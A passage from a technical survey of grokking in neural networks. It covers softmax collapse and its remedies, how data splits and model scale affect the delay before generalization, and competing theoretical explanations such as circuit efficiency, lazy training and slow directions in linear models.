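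This collapse explains why networks without regularization often memorize their training data but fail to generalize, as Neel Nanda and colleagues had seen in a small transformer. When Prieto and colleagues trained an MLP without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113, collapse began before held-out accuracy had improved at all. With more data, held-out accuracy rose until collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. To test whether losing the right answer's contribution to the gradient was responsible, they removed it by hand at epoch 6,000 from a network that was on its way to generalizing, and the network stopped improving.

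They propose two remedies, which have different effects. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

*s*(*x*) = *x* + 1 if *x* ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − *x*) if *x* < 0

With this change, networks that had previously only memorized grokked without any regularization. Their weights grew substantially as they did, so grokking does not always require a shrinking weight norm.

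The second remedy, ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad"), removes from every update the part that points along the current weights. If *g* is the gradient and *θ* the list of weights, the optimizer uses

*g*⊥ = *g* − (*θ*·*g* / *θ*·*θ*) *θ*

⊥Grad removes the delay. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. StableMax lets a stalled network continue learning, whereas ⊥Grad stops the network from wasting updates on scaling up its weights. Prieto and colleagues think weight decay works because it pulls the weights back along the same direction, but only after a period in which the benefit of scaling them up outweighs the decay.

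Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay without changing the optimizer or the loss. Networks learning addition modulo 113 usually receive each number as 112 zeros and a single 1, whose position identifies the number. When the researchers instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, the data became harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together. The task was still the same, so the delay depends on how the numbers are encoded as well as on the arithmetic.

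Neither weight decay nor a special softmax is always necessary for grokking. Gning and Dohmatob prove that their simple model can grok without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues point out that networks with one hidden layer can also grok without regularization if they minimize squared error instead of cross-entropy, because squared error penalizes scores that overshoot their targets.

Rounding errors do not always delay grokking. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), a network with an artificially large, fixed weight norm grokked after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic but had not done so after 60,000 in 64-bit. Softmax collapse affected 31% of examples in the 32-bit run, and the study treats the transition as spurious. At a slightly smaller norm, there was no collapse, and the network grokked at nearly the same time in both formats. The choice of format can therefore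 affect the results of experiments that push weights to extremes. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that the standard loss fails at a precision limit in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, even with a weight decay of 1, and that a corrected loss removes this limit.

Softmax collapse also occurs outside arithmetic tasks, though only for some examples. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that in VGG11, an image classifier, about half the training examples had exactly zero loss after a million steps. In a GPT language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in each step did. Because each step uses a different batch, the examples are unlikely to all collapse at once, which would stop learning altogether.

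Prieto and colleagues tried their remedies on standard image classifiers and a small language model. If naive loss minimization were holding these networks back, the remedies should have helped. The results for accuracy were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (images) | CIFAR-100 (images) | ImageNet (images) | WikiText-103 (text, right word among the top five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
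| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

The only clear improvement came from ⊥Grad on CIFAR-100, and StableMax made results considerably worse on the two larger datasets. The main obstacle in the arithmetic experiments seems to matter little in these runs.

### The split between training and held-out data

So far, the held-out data has mostly been a random sample from the same source as the training data. Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez instead made the two distributions differ. In their first synthetic dataset, each of four classes consisted of two clusters of points, and the clusters were all equally far apart. They removed most of the training examples from some clusters but left the test set balanced. With 2,000 training examples and a sampling rate of 20%, for instance, a rare cluster had 84 examples and a common one had 416.

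Removing the rare clusters completely left test accuracy on a plateau. Restoring a small share of them, only 1% in some runs, led the network to generalize late. These few examples had almost no effect on training accuracy, so the network could reach high training accuracy before it handled the rare clusters properly. The delay persisted with 4,000 and 5,000 training examples.

In a second dataset, clusters of the same class lay close together. With this dataset, the networks generalized late even to clusters missing from the training data, presumably because neighboring clusters provided enough information.

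Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez attribute the delay to the shift in distribution, not to scarce data itself, but their experiments do not isolate the shift. In every run they multiplied the starting weights by eight, nearly the factor that *Omnigrok* used to induce grokking on MNIST, and they saw a delay even when they sampled all clusters evenly. Their results show that uneven sampling can strengthen or prolong a delay in a network with enlarged weights, but not that it can create one in a network with standard weights. They announce a test on MNIST in their introduction but report results only for the synthetic data.

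Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, made a smaller change to the split. A random split often puts a sum such as 14 + 30 in the training data and its reverse, 30 + 14, which has the same answer, in the held-out data. Tian and colleagues kept every such pair on the same side. They still trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, with the same transformer and optimizer. The network grokked with a random split, but with the symmetric split its held-out accuracy stayed low through 150,000 epochs. They repeated the experiment ten times with different splits.

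They call this "anti-grokking". *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) notes that other researchers instead use the term for a late collapse of generalization in a network that has already grokked.

A random split apparently helped the networks find the general rule because the training data then includes a wider variety of pairs. It also leaks some answers, since some held-out sums have a mirror image in the training data. But about half do not, so a network that learned only to ignore the order of the numbers would get roughly 50% of the held-out sums right. The networks that grokked did much better, so leaked answers alone don't explain their accuracy.

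Tian and colleagues measured this variety by counting a pair as covered if at least one of its two orders was in the training data. A symmetric split of half the table covers half the pairs, no more than a random 29% of the table would, while a random half covers about three-quarters. Grokking returned when they loosened the symmetric split so that only 60% of pairs stayed together, which covered 68% of pairs. With random splits, networks grokked when trained on 45% of the table (69.5% coverage) but not on 40% (63.7%). This refines the older observation that networks need a minimum amount of data, because the number of examples alone does not determine whether they have enough.

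The delay may also depend on the rest of the setup. Tian and colleagues trained without weight decay, although weight decay greatly reduced the amount of data that networks needed in the 2022 experiments. Liu and colleagues' toy network generalized even though they treated 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as a single example. That network first added the two embeddings, so it could not distinguish the orders. A transformer that receives the numbers in sequence has to learn from data that their order doesn't matter.

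### Which of these settings are ordinary?

Everyday training resembles the grokking experiments in some settings and differs sharply in others:

| Setting | Experiments with a long delay | Everyday training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.001 with SGD; 0.1 to 5 with AdamW | Often 0.0001 with SGD; 0.01 to 0.1 with AdamW |
| Initialization scale | Standard for arithmetic; 3 to 9 times standard for other data | Standard |
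| Training examples | Hundreds to thousands | Tens of thousands to billions |
| Number format | Mostly 32-bit | Often 16-bit, with the loss in 32-bit |
| Balance of the data | Random samples, or deliberately uneven ones | Often uneven |

Grokking experiments often use ordinary values of weight decay, but its effect also depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. Manir and Rupa's MLP grokked reliably at values as low as 0.0001, after 220,000 steps, and Prieto and colleagues used the same value for their image classifiers. For their language model, Prieto and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.01, so weight decay shrank each weight by at most 0.0005% per step. Training was a single pass through about 100 million words, or roughly 13,000 steps. Over that run, weight decay could have shrunk the weights by less than a tenth, which left no time for a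 slow, late drift toward smaller weights. In many arithmetic experiments, it could halve the weights within 1,000 steps.

The *Omnigrok* experiments on images, text and molecules needed larger starting weights than usual to produce the delay, which is the clearest departure from normal practice. Arithmetic on arbitrary symbols remains the main case in which standard starting weights produce a long delay, and its datasets are small and easy to memorize.

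Uneven data is the most promising candidate for causing a delay in practice, but Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez's experiment would be much stronger evidence for this if the delay still occurred with standard starting weights.

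## Does the delay persist as models and datasets grow?

Everyday training also differs from most grokking experiments in scale. In modular arithmetic, adding data shortens the delay. But practitioners usually enlarge models along with datasets, and a larger model can memorize more. Song and Ye measured how the two changes trade off. They hypothesize that a network groks when it can memorize its training data faster than it can learn the general rule. If it learns the rule first, the rule also fits the training examples, so training and held-out accuracy rise together.

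### How much a model can memorize

Song and Ye compared models and datasets of different sizes by measuring both in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, had trained language models on random strings, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorizing them. They counted how many bits they could save by using the model's predictions to compress the strings. The saving grew with the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised this capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

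Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text. They trained separate models on datasets of different sizes, and held-out loss fell rapidly only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. In their abstract, they write that models memorize until their capacity is full, "at which point 'grokking' begins", but here the change happens as the dataset grows, not as training continues. In the body of the paper they call it double descent. The result suggests that a model has to rely on general patterns once its capacity is full, but it doesn't show any single model generalizing late.

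### Memorization time and generalization time

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on modular division, with half of each table as training data. They used ten primes from 97 to 139 and ten random seeds for each combination of prime and width. For each combination they measured two times:

- **Memorization time** is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random inputs with random answers. This dataset contains as many bits as the division training set but no rule.
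- **Generalization time** is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% held-out accuracy on division itself.

The random answers isolate memorization well. Generalization time is harder to isolate, because a network learning division may spend part of that time memorizing.

For the prime 113, the table has 113 × 112 = 12,656 entries, and half of them, 6,328, form the training set. The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols (the 113 numbers plus the division and equals signs), so each answer takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits to specify, and the whole training set takes about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye's networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize all the answers. This capacity is much lower than the one Morris and colleagues found, perhaps because Song and Ye trained with dropout and strong weight decay.

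Networks with more than enough capacity to memorize the training data still generalized immediately, so having enough capacity does not by itself cause grokking. Some networks with slightly too little capacity to memorize the data also learned the task almost perfectly, so they must have used something more compact than a list of answers.

What mattered more was how quickly a network could memorize. This depended mainly on the capacity fraction *f*, the number of bits in the dataset divided by the number the network can store. With *P* for the number of parameters and *p* for the prime, Song and Ye fitted these formulas:

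memorization time ≈ 12.07 × *e*^(11.11*f*)

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × *p*^(−0.452) × *P*^(−1.11)

For the prime 113, they give:

| Parameters | Capacity fraction | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 720 | 170 | Immediate generalization |
| 500,000 | 0.11 | 41 | 45 | Grokking |

The larger network memorizes and generalizes faster, but memorization speeds up more than seventeenfold and generalization less than fourfold. Song and Ye also fitted memorization time over a different range of capacity fractions, and that fit gives about 880 and 16 epochs for these two networks. The order is the same, but the gap at 500,000 parameters is much wider.

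The networks began to grok at a smaller size than this. At about 138,000 parameters, all ten runs for the prime 113 already had a delay of at least two epochs, so the prediction in the first row is wrong by Song and Ye's own criterion. Across the ten primes, the size at which the two measured times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, but grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller. Some of this correlation is expected, because generalization time and the delay come from the same held-out accuracy curves.

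Song and Ye count any positive delay as grokking, even a single epoch. In one run with about 550,000 parameters, training accuracy reached 99% by epoch 55 and held-out accuracy by epoch 95. That delay of about 40 epochs is tiny compared with the best-known run of 2022, which took more than 100,000 epochs. The crossing helps to predict where a delay begins, but not whether it will be long enough to notice.

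### The forecast for larger datasets

Song and Ye used their formulas, with the second fit for memorization, to predict results for larger primes. As a network grows, predicted memorization time levels off at about three epochs, while predicted generalization time keeps falling. Memorization is therefore faster only within a range of model sizes. A larger prime increases the predicted memorization time, because there are more answers to store, and slightly reduces the predicted generalization time. The range narrows as the prime grows and disappears near 168. Beyond that point, the formulas predict that no model of any size will grok in all ten runs. The 95% interval for this limit is about 149 to 193.

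In tests of the forecast on larger tables, no model size had a delay in all ten runs at the primes 193, 197 or 199. There were five exceptions between the predicted limit and 193: three model sizes at 173, one at 181 and one at 191.

The delay did not disappear completely, since 30 of 190 runs at 199 still had one. At 197, a network with about 3.3 million parameters had a delay of one or two epochs in eight of ten runs. The first five runs all had one, so with five seeds Song and Ye would have classified this network as consistently grokking. According to the fitted formulas, the two times should never cross at 197, but when Song and Ye measured them directly, with five seeds per size, the averages crossed at about 12 million parameters. The experiments therefore support a trend toward shorter and less consistent delays, but not a sharp limit at 168.

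A larger prime also changes the task, so a separate test at 197 is helpful. Song and Ye kept the prime fixed and reduced the share of the table used for training. Consistent grokking returned, and it began at smaller sizes when there was less data:

| Share of the table used for training | Smallest tested network that grokked in all five runs |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 760,000 parameters |
| 30% | About 210,000 parameters |
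| 25% | About 110,000 parameters |

In these experiments, a larger model favors grokking and a larger dataset suppresses it. If both grow, the delay could lengthen, shorten or stay the same, depending on their relative rates of growth.

Grokking also requires a minimum amount of data, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Below it, training does not favor generalization over memorization. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that this minimum is lower for larger models. If that holds generally, a larger model can grok both on datasets too small for a smaller model to generalize from and on datasets from which the smaller model would generalize immediately.

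### Larger models and other tasks

Song and Ye's formula for generalization time is unlikely to hold for all networks. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on the same small addition task. Every run generalized, but the median time to do so rose with size, from 700 epochs to 900 and then 2,300, whereas the formula predicts that it would fall. Ootani's criterion ignores training accuracy, so these figures don't measure the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. The learning rate was also chosen for the smallest network and may have been a poor fit for the largest.

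A harder version of the task, in which the two numbers were written in different codes, makes the learning rate a less likely explanation. Within 15,000 epochs, 7 of 12 runs generalized at 12,000 parameters, 2 of 12 at 1 million and none at 50 million. Lowering the largest network's learning rate or training it three times as long led to at most one success in twelve. Muckatira and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern in language models. On most of their grammar tests, their 35-million-parameter model reached the 80% threshold on unseen phrases before their 130-million-parameter model did. A larger model may therefore have a longer delay because it memorizes faster, generalizes more slowly, or both.

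In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) varied the amount of training data on other algorithmic tasks. In one, a small transformer received two strings of five DNA letters and filled in a 6 × 6 table of scores for aligning them. With more data, the times at which it reached a given accuracy on training and held-out examples moved closer together until they nearly coincided. The same happened with one of the rules they tested for updating a row of black and white cells. With another rule, the network rarely generalized within the training budget, however much data it had. In three-digit multiplication, a clear gap between the two times remained at lower accuracy thresholds, even with large datasets.

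They also tracked memorization and generalization in a single network by attaching four random bits to each score table. The network could learn these bits only by memorizing them. With little data, it learned the tables and the random bits at a similar pace, while held-out accuracy stayed low. With more data, it learned the long tables before the four random bits. This is good evidence for the competition that Song and Ye describe, because the same network was learning both kinds of content at once.

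However, more data did not always mean faster generalization. On the alignment task, the network generalized in the fewest training steps with a medium-sized dataset. With the largest datasets, training and held-out accuracy rose together, but later than with the medium-sized one, so a large dataset can remove the delay without making the rule quicker to learn. According to So and colleagues, chance patterns in a small sample may give the network an easier start, and these patterns fade as the sample grows.

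### Diffusion models generalize first

Image generators provide a test on more natural data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If it minimized its training loss perfectly, it would only reproduce its training images, so a large enough model would eventually memorize them if trained without limit. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, the general rule also fits the training data perfectly.

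In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. A model with 4 million parameters produced good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. It began to copy training images after about 300 steps per image in the dataset, which would be about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nearly 10 million for the largest dataset. On these figures, there would be no delay between good images and copying with a dataset of about 330 images.

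Bonnaire and colleagues found that models with more training images memorized them later, even when every image was used equally often. They used the whole dataset at every step, so the delay doesn't arise simply because each image is used less often when there are more of them. Their analysis of a simplified model suggests that the broad features shared by all the images are quick to learn, while the fine detail that distinguishes individual training images takes longer, and longer still when there are more images.

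Other work supports the link with dataset size. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) reports that memorization time is proportional to dataset size in both image and language diffusion models. It also describes a competition between time scales. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) concludes that large diffusion models rarely memorize in practice because doing so would require more training than any reasonable budget allows.

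The effect of model size matches modular arithmetic less closely. When Bonnaire and colleagues doubled the width of their networks, the times to generalize and to memorize both roughly halved, so larger models memorized sooner but were no more likely to memorize before generalizing. They tested only models with 1 to 16 million parameters, so this may not hold at other sizes. More data favors generalization over memorization in both modular arithmetic and diffusion models. But the diffusion models generalized first and memorized later, the reverse of grokking, and further training made them worse.

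### The scale of language models

Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta's Llama 3 family that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed that much, so the model cannot memorize its whole training set, let alone before it starts to generalize. It could still memorize parts of the text that recur often, although most language models are trained on nearly all of their pretraining text only once.

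If Song and Ye's account carries over to language, a delay is much more likely when the same model is trained further on a small dataset than across pretraining as a whole. A few thousand examples would fill only a tiny fraction of the model's capacity, and it might see each of them many times. But the model would already have learned a great deal from pretraining, which could speed up generalization too. Song and Ye started all their networks from random weights, so their experiments don't test this.

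## What causes the delay, and is the cause specific to deep networks?

Song and Ye could predict where a delay begins by comparing how fast networks memorize with how fast they generalize. That comparison doesn't explain why the general rule takes longer to learn, or why a network that already fits its training data goes on to learn it. Researchers have offered three main kinds of explanation. In the first, two circuits compete inside the network, and weight decay favors the one that generalizes. In the second, the network fits the data with its random initial features and only later learns better ones. In the third, the model learns different parts of the problem at different speeds. This requires neither competing circuits nor feature learning, so it also applies to models that aren't deep.

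### Competing circuits

Varma and colleagues note that cross-entropy loss keeps pushing a network's scores up after it has fitted the training data, and higher scores usually require larger weights. Weight decay works against this, and the network settles where the two effects balance. If two circuits both give the right training answers, the balance favors the one that produces a given score with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

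Grokking then needs a memorizing circuit that is quick to learn and a generalizing circuit that is slower to learn but more efficient. The network memorizes first. As the generalizing circuit develops, weight decay shifts strength from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one, and test performance rises. In their simulation, when Varma and colleagues made the generalizing set of answers less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss stayed high.

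The general rule should be more efficient only if there is enough data. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights to keep its scores at the same level. A general rule already covers the new example and needs no change. The critical dataset size is the number of examples beyond which the rule takes smaller weights than memorizing.

Varma and colleagues tested this in one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. To measure memorization alone, they trained networks on random answers. To measure generalization alone, they trained networks on large parts of the addition table and checked that more than 95% of the size of the network's output came from the rule that solves the task. For a given score, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks did not. But efficiency varied widely between runs,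 and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

If efficiency decides the outcome, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing when it continues training on only a small part of its data, below the critical size, even though its rule still gives the right answer to every remaining example. Varma and colleagues tested this prediction and found that it held, and they named the effect "ungrokking". Final test accuracy dropped from near-perfect to near zero within a narrow range of dataset sizes, which was the same whatever the strength of weight decay. The theory had predicted this too, because stronger weight decay speeds up the change without altering which circuit is more efficient. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but these networks saw none. The result also held on other tasks.

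Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mix of both. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" by training 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12 to 16% of the table). At least six ended with a late rise to middling accuracy, including one that reached 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, so ungrokking is the stronger evidence.

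This account depends on weight decay, yet the best-known run of 2022 grokked without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is therefore incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has its own, weaker tendency toward efficient solutions, which would explain why grokking can still happen without weight decay but takes longer. They also do not explain why generalizing circuits develop slowly, although the delay depends on that slowness.

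### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar and colleagues offer an answer to that last question. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network's output *f* for an input *x* stays close to a linear approximation:

*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

*w*₀ is the starting weights, *w* is the current weights, and ∇*f* is how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. As long as the approximation holds, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which its random starting weights determine. With enough weights, such a model can fit almost any training set, but it generalizes well only if the features happen to suit the task.

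Kumar and colleagues' simplest example is a task whose answer is the square of a weighted sum of *D* inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of *D*² examples to learn it, while a network that can adapt its features needs only on the order of *D*. They therefore expected grokking when the number of examples was between these two amounts, and they found it. They also split the test loss into parts to see why it rose and then fell. The initial features favored linear functions, so the network began by fitting a linear function to a squared quantity, and test loss rose. It fell later, when the hidden units turned toward the weighted sum that determines the answer.

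These networks had no weight decay, but they could still leave the first solution because it fitted the data imperfectly, and the remaining training loss kept changing the features. The features changed slowly because Kumar and colleagues multiplied the networks' output by a large constant. Tiny changes in the weights then changed the output a lot, so the networks could reduce most of their training loss while their features hardly changed.

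They also reinterpret *Omnigrok*. They argue that large starting weights cause a delay because they make training lazy, not because the network has to reach smaller weights. Scaling up the output has the same effect without changing the starting weights. In one experiment, a small network trained on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay grokked while the overall size of its weights increased. Weight decay can still shorten the delay by forcing the features to change. In a one-layer transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and scaling up the output brought it back.

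*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) uses this kind of account to reach a conclusion close to Pope's, that grokking is "a special case of a poorly initialized setup in the lazy regime".

But lazy training cannot fully explain the delay, even in the standard arithmetic experiments. When Kumar and colleagues compared that same transformer with its linear approximation, the two diverged early in training, and the transformer still grokked. They conclude that a switch from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

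### How sharp the switch can be

The mathematics is clearest when the starting weights are large and weight decay is small but not zero. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by *c* multiplies the output by a fixed power of *c*, a property many common designs have.

Let *α* be the factor that enlarges the starting weights and *λ* the weight decay. At first, training hardly changes the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. Weight decay shrinks them all together, so their overall size falls roughly as *α*e^(−*λt*). While the weights are still large, they amplify any small change in direction, and the network can fit its data lazily. The amplification runs out when *α*e^(−*λt*) has fallen to about 1, which happens at

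*t* ≈ ln(*α*) / *λ*

The network must then change direction substantially to keep fitting the data, and it moves toward a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weights. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for very large *α*, the network is still lazy shortly before this time and has left the lazy solution shortly after.

*Omnigrok* gives a delay of the same form, but Lyu and colleagues dispute its explanation. In the networks they study, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every classification unchanged. The same classifier can therefore have small weights or large ones, so small weights can't themselves make a network generalize. The size of the weights matters through its effect on the course of training.

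They illustrate the theorem with a model that has 100,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, of which only three determine the answer. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, where each weight is *u*² − *v*² and training adjusts *u* and *v*. The early solution spreads its weight over many inputs, while the late solution concentrates it on a few. Leaving out constant factors, the early solution would need around 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 examples to generalize, and the late one about 3² × ln(100,000) ≈ 100. With 256 examples, the model fitted its training data quickly, did badly on new data for a long time, and then reached 100% test accuracy.

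A second illustration uses a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 95% of its entries missing. Training first reaches a solution that fits the known entries and fills nearly all the others with zeros, and later finds the simple pattern that generates the whole table. Training loss is low after about 10 steps, but test loss does not drop until about a million steps.

Lyu and colleagues used the same theory to find a case in which longer training does harm, which they call "misgrokking". They kept the type of model from the first illustration but changed the data so that the answer depended on a combination of all the inputs. During training, the model now moved from a solution that suited the task to one that didn't. Test accuracy reached 100% and much later fell to nearly 50%, which is no better than guessing.

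Xu, Vardi and Safran point out in *To Grok Grokking* that the theorem guarantees the network approaches a solution meeting a necessary condition for having the smallest weights, but not that this solution generalizes. The theorem also assumes smooth networks, which excludes those using the popular ReLU function. But Lyu and colleagues saw the predicted effects of weight decay and starting scale in a ReLU experiment on modular addition. Without weight decay, the network eventually generalized perfectly, but the transition was no longer sharp.

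### A delay in two directions

A much simpler model can show the same long wait without learning any features. Consider a linear model with two weights, and let *a* and *b* be their distances from the correct values, both 1 at the start. The training data vary a lot in the first direction and very little in the second, so an error in the second weight barely affects the training loss. New data vary equally in both:

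training loss = 0.5*a*² + 0.00005*b*²

test loss = 0.5*a*² + 0.5*b*²

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It reduces each error at a rate equal to the slope of the training loss, which is *a* for the first and 0.0001*b* for the second. The errors therefore shrink as

*a* = e^(−*t*) and *b* = e^(−0.0001*t*)

and the losses develop like this:

| Time *t* | Training loss | Test loss |
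|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50005 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.00007 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.000007 | 0.07 |
| 23,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.005 |

By *t* = 5, the model has almost completely fitted its training data, but half the initial test loss remains. Training loss falls to 0.005 at about *t* = 2.3, while test loss takes until about *t* = 23,000 to reach the same level. That is roughly ten thousand times as long, which matches the ratio between the two learning speeds. If the model learned the second direction ten times more slowly, the delay would be ten times longer.

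The second error shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time throughout, although a logarithmic time axis would show a long plateau followed by a fall. The size of the gap between fitting and generalization also depends on what counts as fitting the data. If the criterion were a training loss of 0.00001 instead of 0.005, the model would meet it only at about *t* = 8,000, and generalization would take about three times as long as fitting instead of ten thousand times.

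In *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, Amir (2026) proves a general version of this result. In the theorem, training data drive one component of the error down quickly and another slowly. The slow component is small enough for the model to meet the training criterion without reducing it much, but it determines the error on new data. As the slow component's learning speed approaches zero, the delay grows without limit, in inverse proportion to that speed. The model's features are the same at the end of training as at the start.

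Test loss falls smoothly in this theorem, so the theorem explains the delay but not an abrupt rise in accuracy. Amir gets an abrupt rise from the same training process by changing how the model classifies new examples. Each test input is a number between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and the task is to give its sign. The slow component controls whether the model's answers have the right sign, so they all start out wrong and become correct at almost the same moment. With learning speeds of 1 and 0.0001, as in the two-direction example, this would happen near *t* = 6,900. The average squared error would fall smoothly from about 9.4 at the start to about 2.3 by then, and would barely change while the answers switched sign.

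Accuracy therefore jumps suddenly because many examples cross the decision boundary together, not because the model changes suddenly. Amir designed the test problem to make this happen and doesn't claim that ordinary networks organize their outputs this way. But the theorem does mean that a long plateau followed by a sudden jump in accuracy isn't enough to show that a network has learned new features.

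### Linear regression with unseen directions

In the two-direction example, the training data contain at least a weak signal about the slow direction. But a linear model with more weights than training examples gets no signal about some directions, because changing its weights along them doesn't change any training prediction. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran use this to prove that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

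Gradient descent quickly adjusts the weights along the directions that the training data cover. The weights stay near their random starting values in all other directions. These leftover values don't increase the error on the training data, but they make predictions on new data inaccurate. Only weight decay removes them. With a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, halving them takes about 7,000 steps.

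The proof shows that the training error becomes small early, the test error stays above a chosen level long afterward, and the test error eventually falls below any target, provided there is enough data and weight decay is small enough. Earlier theoretical work had left at least one of these stages unproved. In experiments with 100 examples and 1,000 weights, the times to fit and to generalize changed with the training settings as the theory predicted. A two-layer ReLU network showed similar patterns, though its task was only to output zero for every input. Xu, Vardi and Safran conclude that grokking is a consequence of particular training conditions and "not an inherent failure mode of deep learning".

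### Noise first, signal later

Weight decay causes the slow phase in ridge regression, but a weak signal can also cause a slow phase. In the setting that Gning and Dohmatob analyze, the core feature that determines the class has a small amplitude, *ε*, and the other *d* features are noise. By chance, some noise features correlate with the classes of the *n* training examples, so the model can use them to fit much of the training data.

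The noise weights adjust quickly. The core feature's coefficient is a product of two trainable numbers, and it grows in proportion to its current size, so a small coefficient takes a long time to become useful. When there are fewer noise features than examples, the basic time scale for learning the core feature is

1 / (2*ε*(1 − *d*/*n*))

With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a signal amplitude of 0.01, this comes to 500 units of time. The time the noise weights take to settle doesn't depend on the amplitude, but halving the amplitude doubles the wait. A smaller initial core coefficient also lengthens the wait, but only logarithmically.

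When the number of noise features is close to the number of examples, leftover noise can keep test accuracy below the target even after the core feature's coefficient is close to its correct value. Removing that noise takes even longer. With more noise features than examples and no weight decay, the model can fit all the training answers using the noise alone. Nothing then pushes it to learn the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance.

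Varma and colleagues describe the same kind of competition, between a solution that is learned quickly but fails on new data and one that is learned slowly but works. But the prediction of Gning and Dohmatob's model is always a weighted sum of its inputs, and nothing in it favors efficient circuits when weight decay is zero.

### Models that are not neural networks

Miller and colleagues had already found grokking outside neural networks in 2023. In one experiment, they trained a linear regression on two examples to classify a number *x*, given *x*, *x*², *x*³ and sin(100*x*). The useful input, *x*, started with a weight of 0.0005, and the other three started with 0.9. Validation accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and had caught up by around epoch 2,000. Miller and colleagues say they needed these unusual starting weights to demonstrate grokking clearly.

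Miller and colleagues' Gaussian processes needed no unusual starting values to grok. A Gaussian process predicts the answer for a new input from training examples that resemble it, and training adjusts how the model measures resemblance. In one task, the answer depended on three of 40 inputs, and the other 37 were random noise. Validation accuracy also improved late in this task, though in some of the team's experiments it stayed below 100%. Grokking disappeared when the team removed the complexity penalty from the linear regression or the Gaussian processes.

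They also added up to 40 random bits to the inputs of six modular arithmetic tasks and trained a network with one hidden layer on them. The delay grew with the number of random bits, and the growth looked roughly exponential. They explain grokking in general as a process in which a model can first find a complicated solution with low error, and the penalty on complexity then slowly moves it to a simpler one. This fits their linear and Gaussian models, but it can't explain all grokking, because Kumar and colleagues and Gning and Dohmatob found delays without any explicit penalty.

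### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The explanations differ most over what the model learns late and what drives the change:

| Work | What the model does first | What happens later | What drives the change | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Memorizes | A generalizing circuit takes over | Weight decay | Theory incomplete |
| Kumar and colleagues | Fits the data with its initial features | Learns new features | Remaining training loss | Delay can still occur |
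| Lyu and colleagues | Fits the data with its initial features | Moves toward the smallest weights that fit the data | Weight decay | Smoother transition in modular addition |
| *To Grok Grokking* | Fits the directions the data cover | Loses random leftovers in the other directions | Weight decay | Never generalizes |
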